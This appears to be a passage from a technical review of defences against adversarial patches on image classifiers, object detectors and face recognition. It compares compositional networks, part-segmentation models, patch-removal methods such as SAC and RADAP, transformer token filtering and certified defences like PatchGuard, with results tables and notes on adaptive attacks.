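A map of the positions where the outlier model fits best shows which parts of an image the compositional network ignored. In one photograph, the attack pasted in wheel textures, and the network marked them as outliers. This is consistent with the design, because a wheel counts as evidence only where the class model predicts one. The maps also mark some of the background, so they do not outline the patch exactly.

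### Traffic signs

The compositional network did much worse on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. Its clean accuracy was 61.7 per cent, compared with 95.5 per cent for the adversarially trained network. Speed-limit signs have the same shape and colours and differ only in their digits, and the clustering had produced patterns that several signs shared.

Cosgrove and colleagues fixed this in two stages. The first, *part-based fine-tuning*, retrains the convolutional layers so that single features identify the class. A linear classifier predicts the sign from each position separately, and the image's score for a class is the highest probability that class receives at any position. After this training, some patterns responded specifically to the "30" sign and others to the "70" sign.

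The second stage combines two networks, using a method from *Combining Compositional Models and Deep Networks for Robust Object Classification under Occlusion* (Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues, 2019). An ordinary network classifies the image first, and the compositional network classifies it only if the ordinary network's confidence is below a threshold.

The patches in this test covered at most 1 per cent of the image. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the others by multiplying the clean accuracy by the share of attacks that failed.

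| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Texture attack success (%) | Sparse-RS success (%) | Robust accuracy, texture (%) | Robust accuracy, Sparse-RS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 95.2 | 90.1 | 92.6 | 9.4 | 7.0 |
| VGG16 with patch training | 95.5 | 79.9 | 79.4 | 19.2 | 19.7 |
| Compositional | 61.7 | 23.7 | 43.9 | 47.1 | 34.6 |
| Compositional, fine-tuned | 75.9 | 40.6 | 64.2 | 45.1 | 27.2 |
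| Fine-tuned and combined, threshold 0.99 | 85.1 | 36.4 | 66.0 | 54.1 | 28.9 |
| Fine-tuned and combined, threshold 0.95 | 93.0 | 64.4 | 75.8 | 33.1 | 22.5 |

The repair restored clean accuracy but removed most of the combined network's advantage over the adversarially trained one. At 93.0 per cent clean accuracy, the combined network correctly classified 22.5 per cent of images under Sparse-RS, compared with 19.7 per cent for the adversarially trained network. With 1,000 test images, that gap could be due to chance. The combined network still had a clear advantage under the texture attack, at 33.1 per cent compared with 19.2 per cent.

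The combination loses robustness because the compositional network never classifies an image if a patch makes the ordinary network wrong with more than 95 per cent confidence. Raising the threshold to 99 per cent sends more images to the compositional network. In that version, Cosgrove and colleagues also softened the ordinary network's confidence values, which has the same effect.

Ignoring the patch also can't recover the part of the image it covers. In several failures on traffic signs, the compositional network located the patch but misclassified the sign as a similar one, because the patch covered the detail that distinguished the two. Cosgrove and colleagues suggest letting the network output "uncertain" when much of the image is hidden.

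### How fair the comparison was

Cosgrove and colleagues tested the adversarially trained network on stronger patches than those used in training. They placed the training patches at random positions, while both test attacks optimised the position. They thought training on the stronger attacks would take too much computation.

Cosgrove's version of this baseline also did far worse than that of Rao and colleagues, who reached 83.6 per cent robust accuracy on GTSRB with random positions and patches covering about 6 per cent of the image. Cosgrove's version reached only about 20 per cent against patches covering 1 per cent. The two tests differ in network, image size and attack. Rao and colleagues' training patches also avoided the centre, where a speed limit sign has its digits, so the network was not trained on patches there. A baseline trained for these attacks might have come much closer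 to the compositional network.

The other limitation is that both attacks were black-box. A white-box attack would be easy to run, because Kortylewski and colleagues made every step of the compositional network differentiable, but no white-box or adaptive patch attack on these networks seems to have appeared since.

Where O, from the outlier model, exceeds E for every class, a small change to the patch shifts all the class scores by the same amount, so an attacker can't use the gradient to favour a wrong class. An adaptive attacker could instead raise E for the wrong class at every position until it exceeds O.

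The attacker could also try to disturb the features of the uncovered part of the object. The compositional network takes its features from VGG16's fourth pooling layer, where each feature depends on a window 100 pixels wide and neighbouring windows are 16 pixels apart. A square patch covering 10 per cent of a 224-pixel image is about 71 pixels wide, so it can overlap the windows of up to 11 of the 14 positions along each side. Its influence would be weak at the outermost of these positions, but a white-box attacker could optimise the patch directly to strengthen it.

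### Segmenting parts before classifying

In another design, a segmentation network marks the pixels of each part, such as a head or a foot, and a small classifier identifies the object from this map alone. Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues built two versions in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2022). The classifier receives the part map shrunk to 4 × 4 cells in one version, and a confidence score, centre, height and width for each part in the other. Both versions have about 27 million parameters, slightly more than ResNet-50.

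The training objective combines two errors:

L = (1 − c) · L_class + c · L_parts.

L_class is the error in the object's label, L_parts is the error in the part map, and c sets the balance between the two. In adversarial training, the attack increases only L_class, while the trainer reduces both errors.

All the attacks spread faint noise over the whole image, changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 levels, and none used a patch. On Part-ImageNet, with 11 broad classes, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 74.7 per cent clean accuracy and 37.7 per cent robust accuracy. The part-based model with a box for each part had 86.5 and 39.2 per cent. Sitawarin and colleagues chose c so that robust accuracy roughly matched the baseline's, so any gain would appear mainly in clean accuracy.

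Another comparison matched the models on clean accuracy using TRADES, a variant of adversarial training with a setting that balances clean accuracy against robustness. When both models had about 91 per cent clean accuracy, ResNet-50 had 7.7 per cent robust accuracy and the part model had 24.1 per cent.

To find out what the part labels contributed, Sitawarin and colleagues trained the same part model without them. It had 78.1 per cent clean accuracy and 39.9 per cent robust accuracy, so the design alone added about 3 points of clean and 2 points of robust accuracy. The labels added another 8 points of clean accuracy and slightly lowered robust accuracy. Precise outlines weren't essential, since a model trained with only the centre of each part still reached 82.6 per cent clean and 39.7 per cent robust accuracy.

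*Feature Averaging* (2024), a theoretical paper, offers one reason why finer labels might help. In the networks it analyses, single neurons respond to several features at once, and an attack can exploit this by combining those features. Finer labels improved robust classification in both the theory and the experiments.

Part segmentation also reduced errors from ordinary backgrounds. Sitawarin and colleagues trained models without adversarial images and tested them on objects pasted onto backgrounds from other classes. Accuracy was 58.6 per cent for ResNet-50 and 65.1 per cent for each of the two part models.

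### ROCK and the problem of yes-or-no steps

ROCK, the part-based model of Li and colleagues, replaces the small classifier with written rules about which parts should touch. For example, a bird's torso should connect to its head and legs. For each class, the model keeps the largest connected region of every part, checks which pairs touch, and computes

S = Σᵣ Nᵣ · matchᵣ · Pᵣ / Σᵣ Nᵣ.

Here matchᵣ is 1 if the two parts in rule r touch and 0 otherwise. Pᵣ is the segmenter's confidence summed over the pixels of both parts, and Nᵣ is how often the link occurs in the training images. If a class had two rules whose links occurred 900 and 100 times, the rules would get weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If the rarer link were broken, the class would lose only a tenth of that rule's confidence.

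Using matchᵣ makes the model's robustness harder to test. A slight change to the image usually leaves two touching parts touching, so matchᵣ stays at 1 and its gradient is zero. The gradient therefore doesn't show an attacker that a larger change would break the link, and the model can look more robust than it is, as capsule networks did. This problem, called *obfuscated gradients*, misled the developers of many early defences.

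Li and colleagues therefore designed five attacks that avoid the yes-or-no step. Four of them push the segmenter towards a wrong part map, such as one that shows only background. The fifth ignores matchᵣ and follows the gradient of the rest of the score. All five add faint noise to the whole image.

Without adversarial training, ROCK was more robust than ResNet-50, but only against extremely faint noise. On a ten-class dataset, when AutoAttack could change each pixel value by at most 1 level out of 255, ResNet-50 classified 2.9 per cent of images correctly and ROCK 23.3 per cent. With a limit of 2 levels, accuracy was 0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 5.7 per cent for ROCK.

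Some of ROCK's advantage may still come from how it was tested. For each condition, Li and colleagues report the lowest accuracy under any one of their five attacks. If an attacker tried all five on each image and kept whichever worked, accuracy would be the same or lower.

The rules are also the most questionable part of the design, because they contain the yes-or-no step. Under the five attacks at 1 level, a version that segmented whole objects classified 14.4 per cent of images correctly. Segmenting parts instead raised this to 19.4 per cent, and adding the rules raised it to 27.5 per cent.

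The tests of ROCK also give some idea of how much a black-box attack can miss. At a limit of 2 levels, ROCK classified 46.1 per cent of the ten-class images correctly under RayS, a black-box search that uses only the model's final labels, and 5.7 per cent under AutoAttack, with gradients from the strongest of the five attacks. For ResNet-50, the figures were 32.1 and 0 per cent. These were noise attacks, so the size of the gap doesn't carry over to patches. But the 18.0 per cent success rate of Sparse-RS against compositional networks also comes from a black-box search, and a white-box attacker could well do much better.

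### Part labels for all of ImageNet

Few datasets mark the parts of objects, so Sitawarin and colleagues tested 11 broad classes, and ROCK's largest test had 125. For *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 50 people outline the parts in 100 images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, reusing existing outlines for 90 of the classes. A segmentation network trained on these outlines then labelled the parts in the other training images.

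The paper shares its first author with the ROCK paper, and it warns that ROCK's non-differentiable step may have made ROCK look more robust than it is. The new model avoids such steps by using an ordinary ResNet-50 with small extra layers that predict the part map from its internal features at three resolutions. These layers operate only during training, so the finished network needs no more computation than the original, and an attacker can use its gradients as usual.

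All three projects combined part supervision with adversarial training against whole-image noise. The table shows what part supervision added to a ResNet-50 baseline with the same kind of adversarial training. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack, with the same noise limit as in training.

| Model and training | Classes | Noise limit (of 255 levels) | Clean accuracy, without and with parts (%) | Robust accuracy, without and with parts (%) |
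|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitawarin's box version, standard adversarial training | 11 | 8 | 74.7 → 86.5 | 37.7 → 39.2 |
| Sitawarin's box version, TRADES | 11 | 8 | 90.6 → 90.8 | 7.7 → 24.1 |
| ROCK, standard adversarial training | 125 | 8 | 49.6 → 51.6 | 10.5 → 11.8 |
| ROCK, improved variant of TRADES | 125 | 8 | 52.6 → 54.5 | 11.5 → 17.3 |
| PartImageNet++ model, standard adversarial training | 1,000 | 4 | 67.1 → 67.8 | 38.1 → 39.1 |

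With standard adversarial training, using parts raised robust accuracy by only 1.0 to 1.5 points in all three projects. The larger gains came with TRADES and its variant. Much of the 16-point gain in the second row comes from comparing models with very high clean accuracy, where the ResNet-50 baseline had almost no robustness.

The 2026 result is the most convincing of the three because it covers the standard 1,000 classes and uses a differentiable model. The part-supervised network also did better against noise of kinds or strengths not used in training, with an average robust accuracy of 20.8 per cent over four kinds of noise attack, compared with 19.3 per cent for the same network without parts. The best earlier ResNet-50 in the paper's comparison averaged 17.1 per cent, so Li and colleagues gained more from improving the ordinary training recipe (2.2 points) than from adding parts (1.5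 points).

Part supervision could also reduce robust accuracy. Using only the hand-labelled images for it lowered robust accuracy to 33.0 per cent, 5 points below the network with no part supervision. The researchers suspect that the network overfitted to those images. Predicting parts only from the last layers gave 36.9 per cent, also below the baseline. A two-stage model like that of Sitawarin and colleagues reached 38.7 per cent but needed more than twice as many parameters.

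### Patches on a part map

None of the main tests of these three part-segmentation models used a patch. Their robustness to noise may not carry over to patches, as the face experiments of Wu and colleagues showed for models trained on noise.

ROCK's scoring rule limits the score a small patch can produce on its own. Its part map has 28 × 28 cells, and each cell adds at most 1 to a rule's confidence. A patch covering 2 per cent of the image fills about 16 cells, so a false bird entirely inside the patch could score no more than about 16 on any rule. If a real dog's head and torso cover 150 cells at a confidence of 0.8, the dog scores 120 on a rule that uses both parts. Sitawarin and colleagues include a similar limit in the version of their model that shrinks the part map. They convert each pixel's part scores to values between 0 and 1 so that a few manipulated pixels cannot outweigh all the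 others.

These limits assume that the patch changes the part map only in the area it covers. Both segmenters use networks based on ResNet-50, whose receptive fields are larger than the image, so a patch in the corner could in principle relabel the dog's head and torso as parts of a cat. The successful noise attacks of Sitawarin and colleagues similarly changed the part labels of most of the object's pixels but left its outline intact. If a corner patch did the same, the part map would show a cat with a large, connected body, and neither ROCK's rules nor the limit on each cell would prevent the error.

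## Locating and removing the patch

A corner patch can relabel a whole part map because the network still receives the patch's pixels. Another kind of defence finds those pixels and erases them before recognition starts. By 2020, two such defences for image classifiers appeared to work well. Chiang, Ni and colleagues broke both in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) by designing the attack to account for the removal step.

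*Local gradient smoothing* (LGS) relies on the sharp changes between neighbouring pixels that most patches contain. It measures each pixel's contrast with its neighbours, c, and multiplies the pixel by 1 − λc. With λ = 2.3, a pixel with a contrast of 0.4 keeps 8 per cent of its brightness, while one with a contrast of 0.1 keeps 77 per cent. *Digital watermarking* (DW) instead measures how strongly each pixel affects the classifier's error. The pixels with the strongest effects often cluster around a patch, so DW masks areas where they are dense.

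Chiang and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers protected by the two defences. They placed the patches in the corners of the image, as in the defences' original tests. The smallest patch covered about 2 per cent of the image.

| Defence and attack | 42 × 42 patch (%) | 52 × 52 (%) | 60 × 60 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGS, attack ignores the defence | 78 | 75 | 71 |
| LGS, attack includes the defence | 14 | 5 | 3 |
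| DW, attack ignores the defence | 56 | 49 | 45 |
| DW, attack includes the defence | 13 | 8 | 5 |

The first and third rows roughly match the accuracy originally reported for the two defences. The other two rows use the same models and patch sizes, so the reported robustness depended on the attacker not knowing about the defence.

### Optimising through a removal step

Write D for the removal step and f for the classifier. An attacker who ignores the defence looks for a patched image x′ that makes f(x′) wrong. An adaptive attacker looks for one that makes f(D(x′)) wrong, and needs to know how each patch pixel affects the error L after the image has passed through D. By the chain rule, this gradient is the product of two factors:

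∂L/∂x′ = ∂L/∂D · ∂D/∂x′.

In LGS, the multiplication by 1 − λc has a usable gradient, so Chiang and colleagues simply computed both factors.

DW's mask is harder to attack because each pixel is either masked or not, so the second factor is usually zero. ROCK's yes-or-no step has the same problem. Chiang and colleagues avoided it with *backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA). The attack applies the real defence when it computes the classifier's answer, but computes the gradient as if the defence had returned the image unchanged. This approximation is crude but good enough, because DW leaves most of the image unchanged.

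A similar trick works on a segmentation network that marks every pixel whose probability of belonging to a patch exceeds 0.5. If a change to the patch lowers one pixel's probability from 0.60 to 0.59, the pixel stays marked and the true gradient is zero. A *straight-through estimator* treats the mark as if it had fallen by 0.01 too. The attacker can then keep changing the patch in the same direction until the probability drops below 0.5 and the mark disappears.

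### Segment and Complete

LGS and DW follow fixed rules about what a patch looks like. Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, trained a network to find patches and then trained it again on attacks against itself. Their defence, SAC, works in three steps:

1. A *patch segmenter* gives every pixel a probability of belonging to a patch and marks those above 0.5.
2. *Shape completion* extends the marks to cover every square that could plausibly be the patch.
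3. SAC paints the covered area black and passes the image to an ordinary object detector.

The segmenter first learned from 50,000 images containing 100 × 100 pixel patches optimised against the detector. In the second stage, called *self adversarial training*, the attacker ignores the detector and optimises each patch to make the segmenter mark the wrong pixels. The training objective is

min { 0.3 · E[B(S(x), 0)] + 0.7 · E[max_z B(S(x′), m)] },

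where S is the segmenter, x a clean image, x′ the same image with patch content z, and m the true mask. B measures the error in the predicted mask, and 0 is the empty mask that a clean image should get. Nobody has to label anything, since the trainer placed the patch and knows where it is. The detector plays no part either, so the same segmenter can protect different detectors.

Shape completion assumes that the patch is a square of one of a few known sizes. For each possible position of an s × s square, SAC counts the pixels on which the square and the segmenter's marks disagree. It covers every square for which this count is at most γs², so if the true patch is one of these squares, SAC covers all of it. The limit γ starts at 0.1 and rises to 0.37, 0.56 and so on until at least one square qualifies. If none does after 15 rounds, SAC treats the image as having no patch.

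Suppose the segmenter marks only the left 70 columns of a 100 × 100 patch. The marks differ from the true square in 3,000 of 10,000 pixels, so the square qualifies in the second round. So do many squares further to the left, because they contain the same 70 columns. SAC covers all of these squares, an area up to 136 pixels wide and 110 pixels tall. This removes the patch along with a strip of the background or object beside it.

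### Results on COCO and xView

Liu and colleagues tested SAC on 1,000 test images each from COCO (everyday photographs) and xView (overhead images), using a Faster R-CNN detector. The table gives mean average precision for 100 × 100 patches at random positions. The JPEG defence compresses the image to remove fine detail.

| Dataset and defence | No patch (%) | Attack ignores the defence (%) | Adaptive attack (%) |
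|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, none | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| COCO, adversarial training | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| COCO, JPEG | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
| COCO, LGS | 42.7 | 35.2 | 15.9 |
| COCO, SAC | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |
| xView, none | 27.2 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| xView, adversarial training | 22.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| xView, JPEG | 23.3 | 15.9 | 8.3 |
| xView, LGS | 19.1 | 9.8 | 5.4 |
| xView, SAC | 27.2 | 23.2 | 22.1 |

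JPEG and LGS lost most of their benefit under the adaptive attack, as LGS had in Chiang and colleagues' tests. SAC lost about 1 point and left precision on clean images unchanged, whereas adversarial training lowered clean-image precision by 9 points on COCO.

The adversarial-training baseline was probably weak. One pass through the COCO training set took 32 hours on ten graphics processors, so Liu and colleagues stopped after ten passes. They acknowledge that longer training might have helped. Self adversarial training of the much smaller segmenter took eight hours in total. PBCAT, the later composite method, made adversarial training far more effective for person detectors, so the gap in the table is not enough to tell which approach is better.

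Tests with parts of SAC removed show that, on COCO, its resistance to adaptive attacks depends more on self adversarial training than on shape completion. With only the first stage of training, the segmenter reached 18.7 per cent precision under the adaptive attack, no better than adversarial training. Self adversarial training raised this to 40.5 per cent, and shape completion added another 3.5 points. Shape completion helped more on xView, where it raised precision from 15.4 to 22.1 per cent.

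Several steps in SAC have no usable gradient, so its high scores against adaptive attacks could reflect a weak attack. Liu and colleagues tried three ways of attacking shape completion and reported results for the strongest, a straight-through estimator. They also tested SAC against attack methods not used in its training, and precision stayed above 40 per cent on COCO and 21 per cent on xView. SAC also worked against circular, triangular and other patches with the same area as the training squares. It did worse when the attacker could change the patch's pixels only slightly, because faint patches are harder to find.

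### Photographed patches from APRICOT

APRICOT contains 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches in real surroundings. Each patch was designed to make a detector report one of ten kinds of object. Liu and colleagues had people outline the patches, trained a segmenter on photographs of 54 of them, and tested it on 138 photographs of the other six. An attack counted as successful if the detector reported the intended object at the patch with a confidence above 0.30.

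SAC lowered the attack success rate from 7.97 to 2.17 per cent, or from 11 photographs to 3. This is encouraging, but the undefended detector had already resisted more than nine attacks in ten, and the patches had been generated using other detectors and not adapted to SAC. The measure also counts only false objects at the patch, so it does not show whether the detector still found the real objects nearby. The adversarially trained detector did slightly worse than the undefended one, possibly because it had been trained on COCO images with digital patches rather than photographs of printed ones.

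### Patches shaped like glasses and masks

A face has few places for a square patch, but an attacker can use one shaped like glasses or a face mask. *RADAP* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) defends face recognition without assuming any particular patch shape. It trains a patch segmenter on randomly generated irregular shapes and gives extra weight to errors near a patch's edge. It does not train the segmenter on attacks against the segmenter itself.

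To counter such attacks, they add a step called *split and fill* after the segmenter. It divides a 112 × 112 pixel face into 64 squares of 14 × 14 pixels. If the segmenter marks more than 14 of the 196 pixels in a square, the step erases the whole square. Otherwise it erases none of the square. To preserve a square that lies entirely within the patch, an attacker has to hide about 93 per cent of its pixels from the segmenter.

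Each pair in the table shows accuracy on photographs of 100 people, first under an attack that ignores the defence, then under an adaptive attack. Rectangle training, the adversarial training of Wu and colleagues, has no separate removal step, so the two attacks are the same.

| Patch | Rectangle training (%) | SAC (%) | RADAP's segmenter alone (%) | With split and fill (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
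| None | 80.1 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Glasses | 3.2 | 30.8 / 14.4 | 91.4 / 16.5 | 84.7 / 82.9 |
| Sticker | 24.6 | 90.7 / 88.9 | 92.6 / 71.9 | 91.3 / 91.2 |
| Respirator mask | 1.2 | 79.2 / 69.8 | 87.5 / 4.6 | 83.6 / 81.8 |
| Random irregular shapes | 12.5 | 21.8 / 26.3 | 78.9 / 26.4 | 69.8 / 69.8 |

Without split and fill, RADAP's segmenter was also easy to attack. An attack that also targeted the segmenter lowered accuracy from 91.4 to 16.5 per cent on glasses patches and from 87.5 to 4.6 per cent on respirator masks.

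SAC still defended well against stickers when another team attacked it, which makes its original results more credible. It already had trouble with glasses before anyone adapted the attack. Shape completion uses squares, which fit a thin, curved frame badly, so it either misses parts of the frame or has to cover much of the face.

Split and fill appears to solve the problem, but its adaptive results need an independent check. The paper describes a smooth stand-in for the segmenter's threshold but does not explain how the attack got gradients through the fill step, which has its own threshold. If those gradients were poor, the attack would have been weak. SAC's result on irregular shapes also suggests that the adaptive attack was not always strong, because accuracy was higher under it than under the ordinary patch, which an attacker who knows the defence could always use instead. A simple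 test would be to run the full system on the patches that defeated the segmenter alone.

The attacks in this test could change each pixel by at most 30 per cent of the brightness range, but a real sticker can replace the pixels completely. This cap limits the patch's effect on the recogniser but may also make the patch harder to spot.

### Entropy and other cues

Other methods look for a general property that distinguishes patches from natural images. According to Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *STRAP-ViT*, an earlier defence called Jedi looks for high local *entropy*, then uses a second network to complete the suspicious region and restore the picture. In its usual form, the entropy of a region is

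H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of pixels with value k. A plain region has an entropy of 0 bits, one with four equally common values has 2 bits, and one with all 256 values in equal shares has 8 bits. Optimised patches often look like colourful noise and score high.

*STRAP-ViT* reports that a transformer defended by Jedi kept 70.6 per cent accuracy on ImageNet under a 40 × 40 patch, and that LGS gave the same accuracy. Chiang and colleagues had cut accuracy with LGS to 14 per cent using an adaptive attack on a different classifier, so the comparison is little evidence of how well these defences resist adaptive attacks. In PBCAT's white-box tests, Jedi helped against patches but hardly at all against clothing textures.

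A defence that relied on entropy would also be unlikely to remove the plain coloured rectangles that fooled ResNet-50 in the *PatchAttack* experiments, because the inside of each rectangle has no entropy.

Three other defences use different networks to find or replace the patch. PatchZero trains a segmenter, as SAC does, and fills the patch with an average colour. PAD, which does not train on patches, looks for regions that seem unrelated to their surroundings or differ from them in image quality, and outlines them with a general-purpose segmentation network. DIFFender uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step, to find the patch and paint over it. These methods avoid SAC's assumption about squares, but an adaptive attacker can include their networks when optimising the patch, too.

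### Filtering tokens and pixels in transformers

STRAP-ViT works inside a vision transformer, after the network has turned the image into tokens. It needs no training. It converts each token into a set of positive values p that add up to 1, and compares them with q, the average for that position over clean images. The comparison uses the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*,

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q),

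which is 0 when p and q are the same and at most log 2. Here H uses natural logarithms. With just two values, p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.5) give a divergence of 0.10. STRAP-ViT picks the K tokens with the highest divergence and applies a random selection of three operations to them, such as shrinking the token or limiting its length. The other tokens stay as they are.

For a 40 × 40 patch on ImageNet, this raised the accuracy of ViT-B/16 from 3.6 to 78.8 per cent, close to its 80.5 per cent on clean images. K, the number of altered tokens, was between 2 and 8, and the rule was to make it large enough for those tokens to cover at least half of the patch. Each token covers 256 pixels, so a 40 × 40 patch requires at least four.

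The 78.8 per cent figure comes from an attack designed without regard to the defence. The researchers also tested an adaptive attack, optimising a patch to survive all three operations while keeping its divergence below the highest value found in the clean image. They report that accuracy fell by no more than 15 per cent relative to clean images, but give no table or further details. The published tables also contain errors. One lists a top-five accuracy of 100.3 per cent, and three sets of results for a multi-patch attack are identical to those for a different, single-patch attack. The main result therefore needs replication before anyone relies on it.

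*Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) uses a filter designed for images with several patches. For each pixel, the filter takes windows of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 pixels and finds the colour in each with the smallest total weighted distance to the window's colours. This is a kind of median, so a single odd pixel has little influence on it. The filter then combines the three results, giving more weight to the window whose pixels are most alike. A transformer classifies many partial views of the filtered image, and a vote among the results decides the label. The proofs in the next section build on this voting method.

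With four patches in the corners, each covering 1 per cent of the image, Filtered-ViT had 46.3 per cent robust accuracy, against 31.2 per cent for the same kind of voting without the filter. A single patch of 4 per cent reduced Filtered-ViT's accuracy further, to 36.7 per cent. The size of the filter's windows may explain this. In a 224-pixel image, a 1 per cent patch is about 22 pixels wide, so for about half of its pixels even the largest window contains only patch. The filter can blur the pattern at those pixels but cannot replace it with the surroundings. A larger patch has a higher share of such pixels.

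Khanal and colleagues report no adaptive attack. Their clean accuracy is also hard to interpret. They define it as accuracy on unaltered images, which should not depend on the patch added later, yet they report 85.1 per cent in the test with one small patch, 79.8 per cent with four, and 67.5 per cent with one large patch. They do not explain why the figure differs between tests.

The filter also helped with ordinary distractors in two medical images. An unfiltered transformer mistook a pacemaker on a chest X-ray for a lung mass in 74 per cent of trials, while Filtered-ViT did so in 36 per cent. On a brain scan, errors caused by an imaging artefact fell from 85 to 58 per cent. Two images are only an illustration, but they suggest that removing local disturbances can help even without an attack.

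### What the recogniser does with the hole

A recogniser can still misidentify a face when the patch has been located exactly, because it has to work with what is left of the image. In the RADAP experiments, Liu, Shen and colleagues separated the two problems by giving two recognisers the true outline of each patch, as if the segmenter had made no mistakes. One was an ordinary recogniser, and the other had been trained on faces with irregular pieces missing.

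| Patch | No defence, ordinary recogniser (%) | True outline erased, ordinary recogniser (%) | True outline erased, recogniser trained on missing pieces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4 | 89.4 | 94.1 |
| Glasses | 0.0 | 64.2 | 91.4 |
| Respirator mask | 0.0 | 62.0 | 87.5 |
| Random irregular shapes | 5.5 | 55.3 | 78.9 |

The ordinary recogniser still lost 25 points when the glasses were erased perfectly, and training on images with missing pieces recovered most of that loss. In the last column, RADAP's own segmenter scored within 0.1 points of the true outlines under an ordinary attack, so a better segmenter would have gained almost nothing there.

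The black squares that SAC puts over patches cause a related problem for object detectors. They sometimes led the detector to report a television, a traffic light or a suitcase. Liu, Levine and colleagues saw this error more often than they saw SAC miss a patch altogether, and suggest training the detector on images with random black squares. A more realistic fill might also help, as it did for the robot policies given edited images of cluttered tables.

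Filling in the removed area cannot bring back an object that the patch covered completely, but if the camera can move, another view may reveal it. In *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) call patch removal a *passive* defence because it works from a single view and makes assumptions about the attack in advance. Their system combines each new view with a running summary of the scene. A second network is trained to choose where the camera goes next, with rewards for movements that reduce errors and uncertainty over several steps. They report a 95 per cent reduction in attack success across several tasks, but the method needs more than one view, which a fixed security camera or a single uploaded photograph cannot provide.

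### When the segmenter becomes a second target

Adding a patch segmenter makes the attacker's task harder only if a patch that produces strong features in the recogniser is also hard to hide from the segmenter. SAC's segmenter added little difficulty when it had been trained only on ready-made patches, since the adaptive attack left precision at 18.7 per cent. Self adversarial training more than doubled that figure. RADAP's segmenter, which had no such training, failed badly on its own despite being nearly perfect on ordinary patches, so accuracy on those patches is a poor guide to how well a segmenter withstands attacks designed to fool it. The evidence therefore favours segmenters that have been trained against attacks on themselves.

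Cautious rules such as shape completion and split and fill make a patch harder to hide, but they also erase more of the image. On glasses patches, split and fill lowered accuracy under the ordinary attack from 91.4 to 84.7 per cent. An attacker could also exploit the extra erasure. With split and fill, 15 false marks are enough to erase 196 pixels, so a patch that made the segmenter mark a few pixels around the eyes could erase the eyes. An attack on the whole system can in principle find such patterns, but neither paper reports a separate attack designed to make the defence erase the target.

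An explicit segmentation stage is most useful when the patch is compact, most of the object lies outside it, and the recogniser can still identify the object with the patch area removed. It suits large detectors that would take a lot of compute to retrain, because only the small segmenter needs adversarial training. It helps less when the adversarial pattern covers the object. If a segmenter correctly marked all of a shirt printed with an adversarial pattern, removing the marked area would remove most of the person, whereas PBCAT trains the detector to recognise the person with the shirt still visible.

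## Mathematical guarantees against patches

A patch segmenter that has withstood every attack so far may still fail against a better one. A *certificate* rules this out for a particular image. It is a proof that no patch within the threat model can change the defended model's correct answer. If D is the defended model, x a clean image with correct label y, and A(x) the set of all images an attacker could make from x, then

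D(x′) = y for every x′ in A(x).

The proofs rely on the defence's structure, which limits what any patch can do. Nobody could check a guarantee by trying every patch, because a patch of 32 × 32 pixels contains 3,072 colour values, each with 256 possible levels, and it can go almost anywhere in the image.

Most of this research assumes that an attacker who knows everything about the defence can place one square patch, up to a known size, anywhere in the image. The usual ImageNet test uses a 32 × 32 pixel patch, which covers 2 per cent of a 224 × 224 image.

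Checking a certificate requires the correct label, so researchers check labelled test images and report the share that pass, called the certified accuracy. This share estimates how often the defence would work in use, but users can't tell from it whether the answer for a new image is safe.

Chiang and colleagues built the first certified defence in 2020, in the paper that also broke local gradient smoothing and digital watermarking. It uses *interval bound propagation*, which lets every pixel in the patch take any value from 0 to 1 and calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values each unit could reach. For example, a unit that computes 2a − b from two such pixels must lie between −1 and 2. If the true class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score, no pixel values in the patch can make the model misclassify the image.

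These intervals widen quickly from layer to layer, so the network needs special training to keep them narrow, and this training takes a great deal of computation. The method works only for small networks and small images. On CIFAR-10, with a patch covering 2.4 per cent of the image, it had 47.8 per cent clean accuracy and 30.8 per cent certified accuracy. Later methods avoid tracking every unit.

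### Limiting how many features a patch can reach

PatchGuard, the defence by Xiang and colleagues, uses a network with small receptive fields. This keeps down their earlier bound on the number of cells a patch can affect per side, ⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉, where p is the patch width, r the receptive field and s the cell spacing. With p = 32, r = 17 and s = 8, the bound is 48 / 8 = 6, so the patch can corrupt a window of at most 6 × 6 cells, or 36 out of roughly 676.

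Within that window the attacker can produce any scores at all, so PatchGuard adds a step called *robust masking*:

1. For each class, it sets negative scores to zero.
2. It slides a 6 × 6 window over the grid and finds where that class has the highest total.
3. It removes that window and adds up the remaining scores.
4. It predicts the class with the highest remaining sum.

The proof takes only a few lines. For some wrong class, let t be its total outside the window that the patch corrupts, and e the total that the attacker creates inside it. The defence removes the window with the highest total, e′. The corrupted window is one of the candidates, so e′ is at least as large as e, and the final score is

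t + e − e′ ≤ t.

However strong the patch, it can't raise a wrong class above the score that class already had in the rest of the image.

The patch can also erase evidence for the true class. In the worst case, it erases all of that evidence in its own window, and the defence then removes the remaining window with the most evidence for the true class. An image gets a certificate if, for every possible patch position, the true class has at least as much evidence after both losses as any wrong class has outside the patch.

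In the earlier 14 × 14 example, with the patch's influence confined to 2 × 2 cells, the true class would keep at least 104 of its 120 points, which is enough for a correct label on a plain background. If an ordinary distractor gave a wrong class 106 points, the network would still label the clean image correctly, but a patch on the object could change the answer. Clutter that causes no error on its own can therefore still prevent an image from being certified.

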